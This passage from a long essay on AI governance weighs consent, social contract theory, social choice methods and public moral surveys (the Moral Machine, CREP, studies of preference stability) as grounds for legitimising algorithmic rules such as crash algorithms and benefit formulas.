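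Within one country, Rahwan's contract could use those rules. Voters would be its members, legislation would count as agreement, existing law would apply until the legislature changed it, and courts would enforce it against companies. This makes the proposal workable, subject to the obstacles that Cuéllar and Huq describe, but less distinctive. Its new contribution would mainly be methods for turning public values into software and checking the results. Relying on one country's rules also leaves people in other countries without a say.

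Some critics would welcome the narrower version. Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI in *Against “Democratizing AI”*. As Maas and Moreno Inglés summarise his case, participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, and AI does not create the new forms of coercion that would justify these drawbacks. They answer that people can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts have built it into their work. This is a good reason to give people some influence over AI, but it does not show that ordinary legislation gives them too little.

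### Where people's preferences enter

In May 2026, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues gave a more exact account of collective control in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They divide the development of an AI system into stages, ask what people could decide at each one, and match each decision to a type of problem from social choice theory.

| Stage | What people could decide | How to combine their answers |
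|---|---|---|
| Authorising a use | Which standards a system must meet before launch | A vote to select the standards, and the median for each numerical threshold |
| Collecting data | What mix of data to use and what to exclude | Each person divides the total among types of data, and a rule merges the divisions |
| Labelling data | How to classify examples on which people disagree | A vote for one label, or a record of how opinion divides |
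| Choosing a model's design | Tradeoffs such as accuracy against energy use | A vote among workable designs, or a veto on unacceptable ones |
| Aligning the model | Which values should guide its answers | A vote that selects a set of principles |
| Running the system | Which sources and principles it should use | Rules agreed in advance, since nobody can hold a vote on every answer |

This detail matters, for example, when people label the training data. If 70 of 100 people call a remark abusive, the developer can train the model either to follow the majority and classify the remark as abusive, or to predict that opinion is split 70 to 30. A developer who consulted the public only about the model's final principles would already have made this choice for them.

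Bachmann and colleagues also treat a finished system as a kind of voting rule. They write

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*,

where *X* is what a user asks, each *P* is one party's stated preferences, and *Y* is the system's answer. In their example, a chatbot helps school students find university courses. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions each want prominence for themselves. A student who likes video games asks what to study, and the chatbot recommends three computer science degrees.

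An auditor could test this chatbot against criteria for voting rules. Under the participation criterion, nobody should get a worse result by stating a preference. The auditor could ask the chatbot many questions with and without the parents' request, and count how often the parents prefer the answers given without it. Another criterion, Pareto efficiency, rules out an answer if another possible answer would be better for at least one party and worse for none. Over a longer period, the auditor could check whether the chatbot keeps leaving out a university that offers suitable courses. Some familiar criteria are less useful; for example, a chatbot that ignores everybody passes a test of equal treatment.

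This framework mainly clarifies what counts as agreement. Rahwan pointed to social choice theory as a source of methods, while Bachmann and colleagues explain which kind of method suits which decision and how to measure failure. Someone must still choose among the rules and criteria, and different voting rules can produce different winners.

The framework also offers a partial answer to persistent disagreement. At the authorisation stage, people set binding thresholds that a system must meet before launch. Suppose five groups are asked the largest gap in error rates between men and women that they would accept in a hiring system, and they answer 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 percentage points. If the median sets the threshold, a system with a gap of 4 cannot launch, even though two groups would allow it. The groups need not agree on the threshold, because they have a rule for setting it and a default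 if the system misses it. They may still argue about whether the system has met the threshold, and Bachmann and colleagues accept that this could require another collective decision.

Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a member, including the general public, but leave identifying these people to later work. In their own example, universities make up eight of the ten parties, and the students who will use the chatbot are not listed. If all parties had equal weight, the universities could dominate the answers. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council with expert advice could set the weights, but someone would still have to choose the council.

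The framework adds little about how to revise decisions. It allows people's preferences to change over time but gives nobody a right to reopen an earlier decision, and it sets aside the monitoring of systems after launch. It also starts from stated preferences. Bachmann and colleagues recommend deliberation to help people form those preferences, but a chatbot that persuaded everyone to want the answers it already gave would score very well on their tests. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics alone cannot resolve vagueness about safe and ethical AI, and that people must also deliberate about the politics of its development and the setting in which it operates. Bachmann and colleagues largely accept this, since they present their work as a complement to institutions for such deliberation.

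The proposal does not count the company as a stakeholder, because the company ultimately decides what the system does. A threshold the public calls binding will therefore stop a launch only if the company consents or a government can compel it. A legislature could make the tests part of a licence, require companies to publish the results, and order them to withdraw a system that fails. The company would then have to comply even if it disagreed with the public's preferences.

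## Whether an agreement nobody made can justify an algorithm

A legislature can write a crash rule into a licence, but most of the people who live under the rule will never have agreed to it. Rahwan still calls the arrangement a contract. Its defenders can look for consent in what people do, such as staying in a country and using its roads, or argue that people would consent under fair conditions (hypothetical agreement).

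### Consent by staying put

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without their own consent. Few people ever swear allegiance to a government, so he accepted a weaker sign of consent. In his view, anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, whether by owning land, renting a room for a week or travelling on the highway, tacitly consents to its laws while they do so.

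In Locke's account, however, people who have consented only tacitly may end their obligation by giving up their land and leaving. Tacit consent obliges a foreigner who lives quietly under a government for a lifetime to obey its laws, but only an express promise would make that foreigner a member of the society.

On Locke's view, a pedestrian on a public road accepts the law on driverless cars there, including any crash rule in it. But there has to be a law that people can find out about. Locke wanted governments to rule by "promulgated standing laws" (quoted by Chung and Schiff), which do not include a braking delay known only to a manufacturer's engineers.

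The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that staying in a place shows consent only when people think they have a choice. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot simply leave the country. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep. The man stays because he would drown if he jumped off, so his staying does not show that he accepts the captain's authority.

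Hume also argued that tacit consent would justify too much. Suppose a usurper drives out the lawful king and keeps such good order for ten years that nobody rebels. If living quietly under a ruler amounts to consent, the people have consented to the usurper just as they had to the king.

Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who learns about a country's ruler and laws and then chooses to settle there. A modern counterpart is someone who reads a robotaxi company's terms and books a ride in a city that also has buses. A person applying for welfare benefits is more like Hume's man on the ship. If she refuses to let software assess her, she cannot pay her rent. Chung and Schiff make this point about automated welfare decisions, and add that people cannot take a normal part in society without services such as automated tax filing. A taxpayer has even less choice, because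 refusing to file is against the law.

A government could restore some choice by offering a human caseworker to anyone who declines the algorithm. This would help if the caseworker were about as quick and generous as the algorithm. If the human route took six months longer, an applicant with rent due next week would still have no real choice. Some rules also have to apply to everyone. A patient cannot opt out of the formula that ranks a kidney waiting list and keep a place on it, because each patient's place depends on everyone else's.

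### Dworkin's and Nozick's objections

Hypothetical agreement avoids the problem of exit, since it doesn't depend on what anyone has done. But the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". When people sign a contract, their signature is itself a reason to hold them to it, even if they misjudged their own interests, and an imagined signature adds no such reason.

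Dworkin imagines two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other is about to win and refuses. The first player says, probably correctly, that the second would have agreed to abandon such a hand if they had discussed it before the game. Dworkin thinks this is only a way of saying that abandoning the hand is fair, and that nobody without money at stake would deny it. If the second player could show that it was unfair, what he would have agreed to before the game would be no reason to abandon the hand.

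On Monday, the owner of a painting doesn't know its value and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday, he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have accepted that price on Monday. Similarly, a crash rule may be a good bet for someone behind a veil of ignorance, who doesn't know whether they will be a passenger or a pedestrian, but a bad one for the pedestrian now standing in front of the car.

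A defender of Rawls can answer that the veil only stops people from rigging the rules in their own favour. Dworkin replies that if the rules the veil excludes are obviously unfair, we can reject them for that reason and don't need the veil. If they are not obviously unfair, he says, the veil does more than prevent rigging, because it changes which choices are in people's interests.

Dworkin accepts that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would agree. The doctor is judging the man's own will at the time, and the man loses nothing by being unable to answer. Software that predicts how real people would vote, such as the system Noothigattu and colleagues built, seems closer to this case than to Rawls's veil of ignorance. But the doctor relies on a prediction because the patient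 cannot speak, whereas welfare recipients can be asked. When Amsterdam consulted the council that represented them, its members objected.

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argued that justice in what people own depends on what actually happened. A thief has no right to his victims' money, even though they could have given it to him. Nozick contrasted this with logic, where a conclusion that follows from true premises is true even if nobody ever deduces it.

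This example is not decisive against Rawls, who claims that people would have good reason to agree, not merely that they could. But even if the victim was generous and would have given the money to anyone who asked, the thief still stole it. Chung and Schiff report that Nozick rejected hypothetical consent in politics for a similar reason: the fact that people would accept something under imagined conditions gives nobody permission to impose it on them in reality.

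Nozick also denied that people owe something in return for benefits they never requested. In his example, neighbours set up a public address system and take turns providing the entertainment. In a passage that Power & Market quotes, he argues that a person who has enjoyed the broadcasts for 138 days need not give up a day when their turn comes, since they may not think the benefits are worth it. By this reasoning, a city couldn't claim that residents must accept its algorithm merely because it processes their applications faster. Nozick would already have objected to taxing people to fund a public benefits system, though, since he compared redistributive taxation to forced labour.

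### A reason without a promise

The best reply concedes that hypothetical agreement binds no one. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, gives the example of a woman who promises a man $25 to weed her garden. She owes him the money once he does the work. If he had weeded the garden without asking, she would owe him nothing, even if he could prove that she would have agreed to pay. Stark argues that hypothetical agreement can still show that a political principle is justified, meaning that everyone has reason to accept it. Whether people must obey it and whether the state may force them to are separate questions. For example, an American can think Canada's laws are justified without having to obey them in the United States.

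Dworkin would say that the imagined agreement is unnecessary even for this purpose, since we could state the reasons for the principle directly. Stark answers that this misreads Rawls, for whom a principle is just because people would choose it under fair conditions. Their choice would be redundant if they picked the principle because it was already just. Rawls needed such a test because citizens disagree deeply about morality, so a principle that applies to all of them cannot rest on one group's moral doctrine.

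Stark's reply shows that the argument is not empty, but the result still depends on how the theorist describes the choosers and what they know. Rawls defended his description by saying that we already accept its conditions or could come to accept them after reflection. Dworkin himself found the original position persuasive, and traced its appeal to the deeper principle that everyone has a right to equal concern and respect. He and Stark therefore disagree about whether the reasons for a rule can be separated from the imagined choice, but neither thinks the choice creates a promise, and that agreement matters more for a regulator.

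People may still have a duty to obey a justified rule, but an agreement nobody made cannot create that duty. Rawls thought people have a natural duty to support just institutions that apply to them. Hume thought people must obey governments because society could not survive otherwise. He added that the duty to keep promises rests on the same need, so basing obedience on a promise adds no justification.

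The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Stark quotes, says that a political system comes as close as possible to being voluntary when everyone has sufficient reason to accept it. Stark thinks this is somewhat misleading. If surgeons operate on a patient against her will, the operation is not voluntary, however good her reasons for having it.

### Fairness and authority

An algorithmic contract has to both show that a rule is fair and give someone the authority to impose it. A philosopher might work out the fairest formula for allocating kidneys, but a hospital technician who secretly installed it would have no right to do so. The board of a transplant network, however, may have the authority to adopt a less fair formula.

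| Kind of agreement | Does it show that a rule is fair? | Does it give someone authority to impose the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Express | Not reliably, since people in need may accept bad terms | Yes, over those who agreed freely |
| Tacit | No, since people stay for many other reasons | Only over those who had a real alternative |
| Hypothetical | Yes, if the imagined conditions are fair | No |

Only express agreement creates authority without a further argument about exit or duty. Hume called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, where it exists. But a whole society can hardly ever give express consent. Locke admitted that illness, business and differences of opinion make unanimous decisions nearly impossible, so he proposed that everyone first agree to form a community, in which the majority can then decide for all.

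A majority vote on an algorithm therefore binds the losing side only if its members have already agreed to accept majority decisions or have some other reason to accept them. Hume doubted that even celebrated examples of popular consent involved much consent. He wrote that after England's revolution of 1688, a majority among 700 people decided who would rule nearly ten million, and that in Athens, fewer than a tenth of the people who had to obey the laws had voted for them.

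Leben's crash algorithm, like any rule a theorist derives from fair conditions, can at most accomplish the first task. A citizens' jury also contributes mainly to that task, and the authority must come from the council or legislature that adopts its advice.

### Five theories and a substitute for consent

Chung and Schiff test AI governance against five social contract theories. They consider three kinds of legitimacy: whether those in power follow established procedures, whether they meet moral standards, and whether the people they govern recognise their authority. They also ask whether consent is explicit, tacit or hypothetical. They find that current AI governance falls short in some way under all five theories, and each theory has difficulty with AI.

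| Theorist | What makes authority legitimate | The difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | A sovereign keeps the peace, after subjects authorise it once | A police algorithm could pass by lowering crime, even if it unfairly targeted some communities |
| Locke | Government protects people's rights, with consent they can withdraw | People cannot withdraw from services they depend on |
| Rousseau | Citizens make the laws they obey | Officials can put policy into software that citizens never discuss |
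| Rawls | Free and equal people would choose the principles | People cannot judge a system's fairness if they cannot find out how it works |
| Nozick | Government respects individual rights and voluntary agreements | A company can control access to jobs and credit without violating anyone's property rights |

Chung and Schiff propose combining the theories. They take from Hobbes the requirement that a named authority be legally responsible for each public AI system, and from Locke the ability to reverse decisions that affect people's rights. Rousseau contributes public participation, Rawls tests of fairness, and Nozick practical alternatives for people who do not want to use a system.

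Where people cannot opt out, Chung and Schiff would replace explicit consent with safeguards that approximate the conditions under which people could consent. For example, citizens would have a period to review and challenge the new rules before a tax agency made a major change to its software. Recipients, caseworkers and technologists would examine a welfare algorithm's rules together before a government introduced it.

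These safeguards would expose mistakes and make officials explain themselves, but they would not amount to consent. Chung and Schiff call the tax agency's review period an "opt-in" window, but it would give taxpayers only a right to be heard. Those who objected would still have to follow the new rules if the agency rejected their challenge.

Chung and Schiff also want governments to track whether people believe algorithmic decisions are fair. Such surveys could warn officials of a problem, but a good result would not show that a system was legitimate. Hume observed that people who once saw a ruling family as usurpers gradually come to regard them as lawful rulers. Approval of a benefits algorithm could rise in the same way, simply because applicants had forgotten there was an alternative.

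The parts of the combined theory can also conflict. A test of fairness based on Rawls might require the government to redistribute money, which Nozick's theory forbids. Chung and Schiff provide no rule for deciding which principle should prevail.

### Rousseau's demand for participation

Rousseau would have thought a fair rule with good safeguards was not enough. In *The Social Contract*, he argues that the people who are subject to laws should make them. Obeying a law they made themselves leaves them free, and obeying someone else's does not, even if the law is good. Participation therefore matters even when others could find the right rule without it, just as an adult whose guardian makes every decision for her has reason to complain even if all the decisions are good.

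Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau’s “General Will” and AI*, applies this argument to large technology companies. He argues that AI weakens the general will by putting public debate in private hands, individualising what people do, and eroding their personal and collective will. He also warns of technological despotism. His remedy begins with education and media coverage of AI, so that a general will can form. People would then express it through public participation platforms, and their part in decisions about AI would renew the social contract. The order matters because Rousseau distinguished the general will from the sum of private wishes, and a survey of people who have not thought about the common good collects private wishes.

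Rousseau's standard was stricter than most modern proposals. He held that a law is void unless the people ratify it in person, which would rule out laws made by a parliament or a citizens' assembly. But he accepted a form of tacit consent, although Chung and Schiff say he rejected it. He wrote that living in a free state counts as consent to its founding contract. He limited this to free states because elsewhere, he thought, family, property or the lack of a refuge might keep people there against their will. But the same things can keep people in a free state, so Hume's objection applies to Rousseau's version too.

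Even a vote of the whole people leaves a losing side. Rousseau said that citizens who are outvoted have learned that they were mistaken about the general will. This is hard to accept when a vote divides public money, since a poor minority may understand its own needs and still have fewer votes. A more modest argument for participation is that an equal vote gives nobody a higher status than anyone else, so the losers have a reason to accept a result they did not consent to.

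### A fair benefits formula that never went to a vote

Suppose a city has 1,000 hardship grants and 3,000 applicants. The council has told officials to help the people in greatest need, and the officials have written a formula that scores applicants on rent, income, health and number of children. Auditors find that the formula treats similar applicants alike. Philosophers who examine it conclude that people would accept it if they did not know their own circumstances. Neither the council nor the public has seen the formula. Farah, who has three children, applies and does not get a grant.

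Applying did not amount to consent, because her rent was due and no other fund would help her. Locke's argument from enjoyment is especially weak here because she has received nothing from the fund. If she complains that the formula is unfair, the officials can still explain their reasons. They may suspect that she objects only because she lost, and so is as self-interested as the poker player with the winning hand. But if she shows that the formula overlooks an important cost, such as childcare, they cannot dismiss her by saying that imaginary people accepted the formula.

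Now suppose there is a second formula, which gives more weight to children and less to rent, and the philosophers find that people could accept either one under fair conditions. Both formulas would give grants to the same 850 applicants. The first would also give grants to another 150, and the second to a different 150, including Farah. Fairness does not determine which formula to use, so whether each of these 300 people gets a grant depends on who has the authority to choose.

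The officials can cite the council's instruction, which authorises them to run the fund and turn people away but gives little guidance on whether a third child should count for more than a high rent. If the council had compared the two formulas in public and voted for the first, Farah would still have lost without consenting, but she would have known who made the choice and could have campaigned to change it. Someone who accepts Rousseau's strict standard would want all the city's residents to vote on the formula themselves. That would give the choice a stronger democratic basis, but since most residents will never need the fund, they might give the formula little thought.

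The lack of a vote does not entitle Farah to a grant. Nobody has authorised the second formula either, and paying her would mean taking a grant from someone who qualified under the first. The city should keep the fund running, because 1,000 people need the money now and the first formula is a fair way to distribute it. The officials should publish both formulas, hear from applicants, and ask the council to choose between them before the next round of grants.

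## How binding public moral intuitions should be

Suppose the council surveys residents before it chooses between the two formulas for hardship grants, and 60 per cent want a third child to count for more than a high rent. The councillors still have to decide how much that majority matters. People who write about public moral intuitions, meaning the judgments ordinary people make about moral cases, disagree on the same point. Their positions run from treating the public's answer as an order to ignoring it:

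| Weight of public intuitions | What the council would do with the 60 per cent |
|---|---|
| Binding | Adopt the formula that favours children |
| Decisive when experts are divided | Adopt it only if the specialists cannot agree |
| One reason among others | Count the majority in its favour, but reject it if stronger reasons oppose it |
| A forecast of public reaction | Choose on other grounds and prepare for complaints |
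| Irrelevant | Choose on other grounds and disregard the survey |

### Where the authors stand

Hardly anyone openly argues that public moral intuitions should be fully binding. The voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from Moral Machine data comes closest, because the car does whatever the model predicts the public would choose and no official reviews the decision. Defenders of the Moral Machine often reply to critics that the website was only meant to start a conversation. In *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, Furey and Hill (2020) respond by quoting Noothigattu and colleagues' claim that their system "arguably, can make credible decisions on ethical dilemmas".

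The Moral Machine's own team rejects this use of its data. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, team members write that visitors' preferences should not be "directly translated into policy" or handed to engineers to program into cars. They suggest, as in their 2020 article, using the preferences to break ties when experts are divided and to warn experts who plan to overrule the public. The two positions are compatible if the voting system was only a demonstration. But Furey and Hill have a point, since a car that ran the system would skip the expert review the team asks for.

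Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) take the middle position in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They call public support a "pro tanto" reason for a policy, meaning it counts in the policy's favour but other reasons can outweigh it. They would give it more weight where moral theories reasonably disagree and less where they converge, so they also accept part of the tiebreaker view. Rahwan's position is somewhere near theirs, since he answered Lippmann that public values must influence the standards for judging algorithms.

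The philosopher Peter Singer is at the far end of this debate. Savulescu and colleagues quote him as saying that "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments". He suspects that these judgments come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that helped groups survive in the distant past. The bioethicist John Harris similarly calls the Moral Machine "useless".

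### Harris's case for ignoring the survey

In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in the Ethics of Self-Driving* (2024), Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply one by one to the objections Harris set out in *The Immoral Machine* (2020).

Harris first objects on legal grounds that a mature democracy does not impose death on innocent people without considering everything relevant. He cites the case of two shipwrecked English sailors who faced a murder charge in 1884 for killing and eating their cabin boy, although they had done it to save themselves and a third man. More than a century later, doctors in Manchester had to go through a long legal process before they could separate conjoined twins in an operation that would kill the weaker one. Harris thinks researchers are extremely naive to try to settle such deaths in advance from answers on a website.

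Harris also thinks the researchers misunderstand public morality. A society develops its morality slowly, and often painfully, through history, art, literature and personal experience. The website instead collects preferences "given instantly and thoughtlessly, as if playing a computer game". Even a majority that has thought carefully can be wrong, and Harris compares the project to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer.

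Paulo and colleagues answer the legal objection by pointing out that laws change. Legislators may respond to what the public wants if they respect constitutional rights, so a preference is not immoral merely because it conflicts with current law. The sailors also acted in an emergency, whereas a regulator writes a general rule for crashes that will recur. This reply shows that it is legitimate for researchers to ask the public about life and death. It does not weaken Harris's demand for a careful process between the survey and the rule, which people who give public opinion moderate weight can accept.

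The comparison with a flat earth assumes that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Paulo and colleagues note that philosophers dispute this. They also cite the political philosopher David Miller, who thinks a theory of justice should be tested partly against everyday beliefs about justice.

Savulescu and colleagues offer a stronger reply. They argue that moral theory can't free anyone from relying on intuitions, because philosophers use their own to build and test their theories. Ignoring the public, they say, would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Philosophers are not obviously better judges of particular cases either. The order and wording of dilemmas affect their judgments too, and a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found no evidence that any level of expertise reduces the effect.

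Harris could answer that philosophers publish arguments, which other people can criticize, while a click comes with no argument. That is a good reason to prefer explained judgments to clicks. But members of the public can explain their judgments too, as the jurors in Manchester and Coventry did, so it isn't a reason to leave the public out.

### One crash or a general policy

In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Jaques objects that the website asks visitors to decide what should happen in a single crash. An algorithm "isn't a person, it's a policy", Jaques argues, and a choice that seems acceptable once may be terrible as a rule for every car.

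Many people would swerve to save a baby in a pushchair even if the car then hit an elderly person. Jaques asks what a supermarket car park would be like if every car followed that rule. Children could run about safely, but cars veering to miss them would endanger older shoppers, who would lose access to public places. A rule that cars must avoid people in the road, even by driving onto the pavement, would make it safer to walk in the road. If cars instead spared only pedestrians crossing legally, the rule would in effect punish jaywalking with death.

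The car park example is exaggerated, because cars there move slowly and can nearly always brake, but the argument also works with realistic numbers. Suppose in 100 crashes a year a car must hit either a younger or an older person. About 50 older people die if the choice is random, and 100 die if the cars always spare the younger person. Visitors don't see this total because they judge 13 separate dilemmas.

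Jaques would rather redesign streets to prevent crashes than choose who gets hit. A city can put crossings where people need them, keep sightlines clear and add guardrails, and it might leave the few remaining cases to chance. The website offers none of these options. Her objection is mainly to the question the website asks, and she hopes someone can design an equally entertaining game about policies. She supports constitutional protections for minorities, so she would not let a majority's answers bind a regulator, but her argument leaves room for giving some weight to public judgments about whole policies.

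### Prejudice and the missing option

The Moral Machine had no questions about whether a car should spare people of the visitor's own ethnic group or religion. Savulescu and colleagues think many visitors would have said yes, because smaller studies have found that people favour compatriots over foreigners and sometimes discriminate by race, social class or disability. If survey results were binding, the people who write the survey would decide which prejudices were built into the cars. Requiring a strong majority would not keep prejudice out, because large majorities once believed that women should be subordinate and that heretics deserved punishment.

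Jaques adds that the website invites prejudice, because a visitor who knows only that one pedestrian is an executive and the other is homeless has nothing else to base a choice on. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested whether people would make such distinctions if they could decline to. In one study, as Paulo and colleagues report, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain said how self-driving cars should be programmed, and some of them could choose to treat both groups equally. Only that option did not mention killing, so it may have looked as if nobody would die. A second study, with 843 Americans, used corrected wording.

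| Options offered | Spare children over the elderly | Save more lives over fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two groups | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| Equal treatment added, without the word "killing" | 22.2% | 60.0% |
| Equal treatment added, with corrected wording | 38.8% | 81.6% |

The Moral Machine team replied that its visitors could also choose equality. After their 13 dilemmas, 585,531 of them saw sliders showing the preferences their choices implied, and they could move any slider to the middle. More than 99 per cent moved at least one, but the strong preferences, including the one for the young, remained strong. Paulo and colleagues suspect that some visitors did not want to contradict the choices they had just made. They also point out that "equal treatment" is ambiguous, since it could mean ignoring personal characteristics or tossing a coin, which would often result in the larger group being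 killed.

The preference for saving more lives survives both tests fairly well. The preference for sparing the young is much less secure, because most people in Bigman and Gray's studies dropped it once they could refuse to choose by age.

### Germany's ban on distinctions by age

Germany relied on a commission of experts, appointed by its transport minister in 2016, to write rules on the ethics of automated driving. The rules appeared in the transport ministry (BMVI) report *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). They forbid distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. The commission also put human life ahead of property, according to a summary by iMOVE Australia, and ahead of animals, as most Moral Machine visitors did.

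The commission and the visitors disagree about age. The Moral Machine team listed sparing the young among three preferences that could serve as building blocks for a universal machine ethics, but the strength of this preference varies by region. Savulescu and colleagues note that visitors in the Eastern cluster of countries cared more about sparing people who obey the law than about sparing the young, and that visitors in the Southern cluster favoured high status almost as strongly as youth. A regulator who adopted only the "strongest" preferences would therefore have to decide whose preferences to count.

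The experts had trouble agreeing on how much the number of victims should matter. Their rules prohibit offsetting victims against one another but accept general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Behavioral Scientist says this appears to be an attempt to combine two contradictory opinions, and that public preferences could help decide between them. Jean-François Bonnefon, a Moral Machine co-author, regretted that German citizens had no chance to state their preferences, "especially when the specialists disagreed".

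The two rules may be less contradictory than they look. Slowing down near a school lowers the risk of injury without trading one person for another, while steering into one pedestrian to save two makes such a trade. The invented fleet's settings fall between these cases. The protective setting shifts risk from passengers to pedestrians, but nobody can identify in advance which pedestrians will die. A manufacturer could not tell from the two rules whether this is permissible programming or forbidden offsetting.

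The dispute over age may also be smaller than the Moral Machine suggests. In Bigman and Gray's second study, 61.1 per cent of participants chose to treat children and the elderly equally, which is close to what the commission requires. The participants were American, but the result still gives a German official some reason to doubt that the ban goes against public opinion.

### Collective reflective equilibrium in practice

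Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding which public preferences should influence policy. They adapt it from Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares their judgments about particular cases with their general principles and revises both until they fit together. The new version, CREP, replaces one person's judgments with data about the public's. It has three steps:

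1. **Screen the data.** Researchers exclude answers that depend on mood, wording or the order of the questions, and make sure that respondents understood the question, had time to think and represent the population. Where they can, they also compare what people say with what they do. Some experiments with virtual reality, for example, suggest that people are more willing to sacrifice a few to save many than their answers to hypothetical dilemmas indicate.
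2. **Compare the remaining preferences with moral theories.** A preference gains support from each serious theory, principle or guideline that agrees with it. If all or most reasonable theories reject a preference, it drops out, however popular it is.
3. **Deliberate.** Citizens' juries or assemblies clarify what the public thinks and why. Policymakers, advised by ethicists, lawyers and technical experts, then look for a policy that fits both the preferences and the theories, and send it through the ordinary democratic process.

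CREP looks for policies that several rival moral theories support, whereas Rawls's method tries to find the correct theory. Such policies are easier to justify to people who disagree about morality, and safer for a government that doesn't know which theory is right.

Savulescu and colleagues try the procedure on self-driving cars, using three moral theories. Kantian ethics, as they apply it, forbids trading some people's rights for the good of others. Utilitarianism requires maximizing total well-being. Contractualism requires whatever people would choose behind the veil of ignorance.

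| Preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against, on a strict reading | For | For | Keep |
| Spare women over men | Against | Against | Against | Discard |
| Spare the young over the old | Against | For | Probably for, if the gap is large | Leave open |
| Spare non-disabled people over disabled people | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, for the most severe disabilities | Leave open |

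They also discard preferences based on ethnicity or religion, because no reasonable theory supports them. In separate research, people favoured a non-disabled person over a disabled one even when the disability was mild. This preference may rest on a factual mistake, since many disabled people report being highly satisfied with their lives.

A strict Kantian would toss a coin to decide whether to save a smaller or a larger group, because this gives everyone the same chance of rescue. Few people accept this. In one survey, only 2 of 109 participants would have tossed a coin to decide between saving one life and saving five.

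This procedure handles the clearest prejudices well and explains why a preference that millions of people share can still be given no weight. Its other verdicts depend on which theories the deliberators include and how they define them. Contractualism supports saving more people here because this version, like Harsanyi's, assumes an equal chance of being anyone involved. Leben also follows Rawls, but his algorithm considers the number of people harmed only when the harms are exactly equal. If the table used his version, only one of the two theories that now support saving more people would still do so in most real crashes.

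The first step may also have been too lenient. Savulescu and colleagues accept the Moral Machine's results as fairly robust, partly because no demographic group had the opposite preferences, and partly because pictures and written descriptions produced the same answers. But a test that varied only the presentation could not detect the effect of a missing option, and Bigman and Gray found that this effect was large for age. Furey and Hill describe another problem that screening ought to catch. One character on the site carries a medical symbol, and some of Furey and Hill's relatives thought the character was a doctor, while others thought it was a patient.

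There is no rule for the cases that remain open. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, concedes that it is "not exactly clear" when deliberators should revise a theory and when they should revise an intuition. In his example, a single ventilator could give 20 more years to either a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old, and the public strongly favours the younger patient. Utilitarianism offers no reason to agree, since the gain in years is equal, so Savulescu appeals to desert, arguing that the younger patient deserves more because they have had less of a good life. The argument is respectable, but if deliberators may keep adding principles until one supports the popular answer, the second step will exclude little.

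### Do people give the same answer twice?

A regulator who gives public intuitions any weight also needs to know whether people hold them firmly. Most proposals rely on surveys in which each person is questioned only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of invented kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. Three of these pairs had an obvious answer, and three were meant to divide opinion. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study, which described patients by four characteristics, and 52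 in a second, which used five.

Stability was the share of times that a person picked their own more frequent choice, so it ranged from 50 per cent for someone who chose each patient equally often to 100 per cent for someone who always chose the same one. On the obvious pairs, average stability was at least 99 per cent in both studies. On the three divisive pairs in the second study, it was between 86 and 88 per cent. Someone who saw such a pair 20 times would typically have gone against their usual choice two or three times. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer.

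Carelessness does not seem to explain why people sometimes departed from their usual choice. On one divisive pair of patients, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they did so and 9.1 seconds when they did not. They changed their minds most often when their own priorities, as estimated from all their answers, ranked the two patients nearly equal. Some may have been indifferent, in which case alternating between the patients is consistent, although the choice would still matter to the patients.

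The researchers also trained a separate model on each session's answers. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4 per cent for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the modelling itself, since even models of an artificial participant who always followed a fixed rule agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time.

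These samples were small, and the participants were lay people with nothing at stake. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found much the same. The 404 people in its analysis completed three to five sessions each and changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Models trained on different sessions agreed less as the time between the sessions grew.

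The study grouped participants by how much their answers and their models changed. For the 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable, a model trained on their own choices made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often than for the most stable group. The models' errors for these 153 people also tended to increase with time since training.

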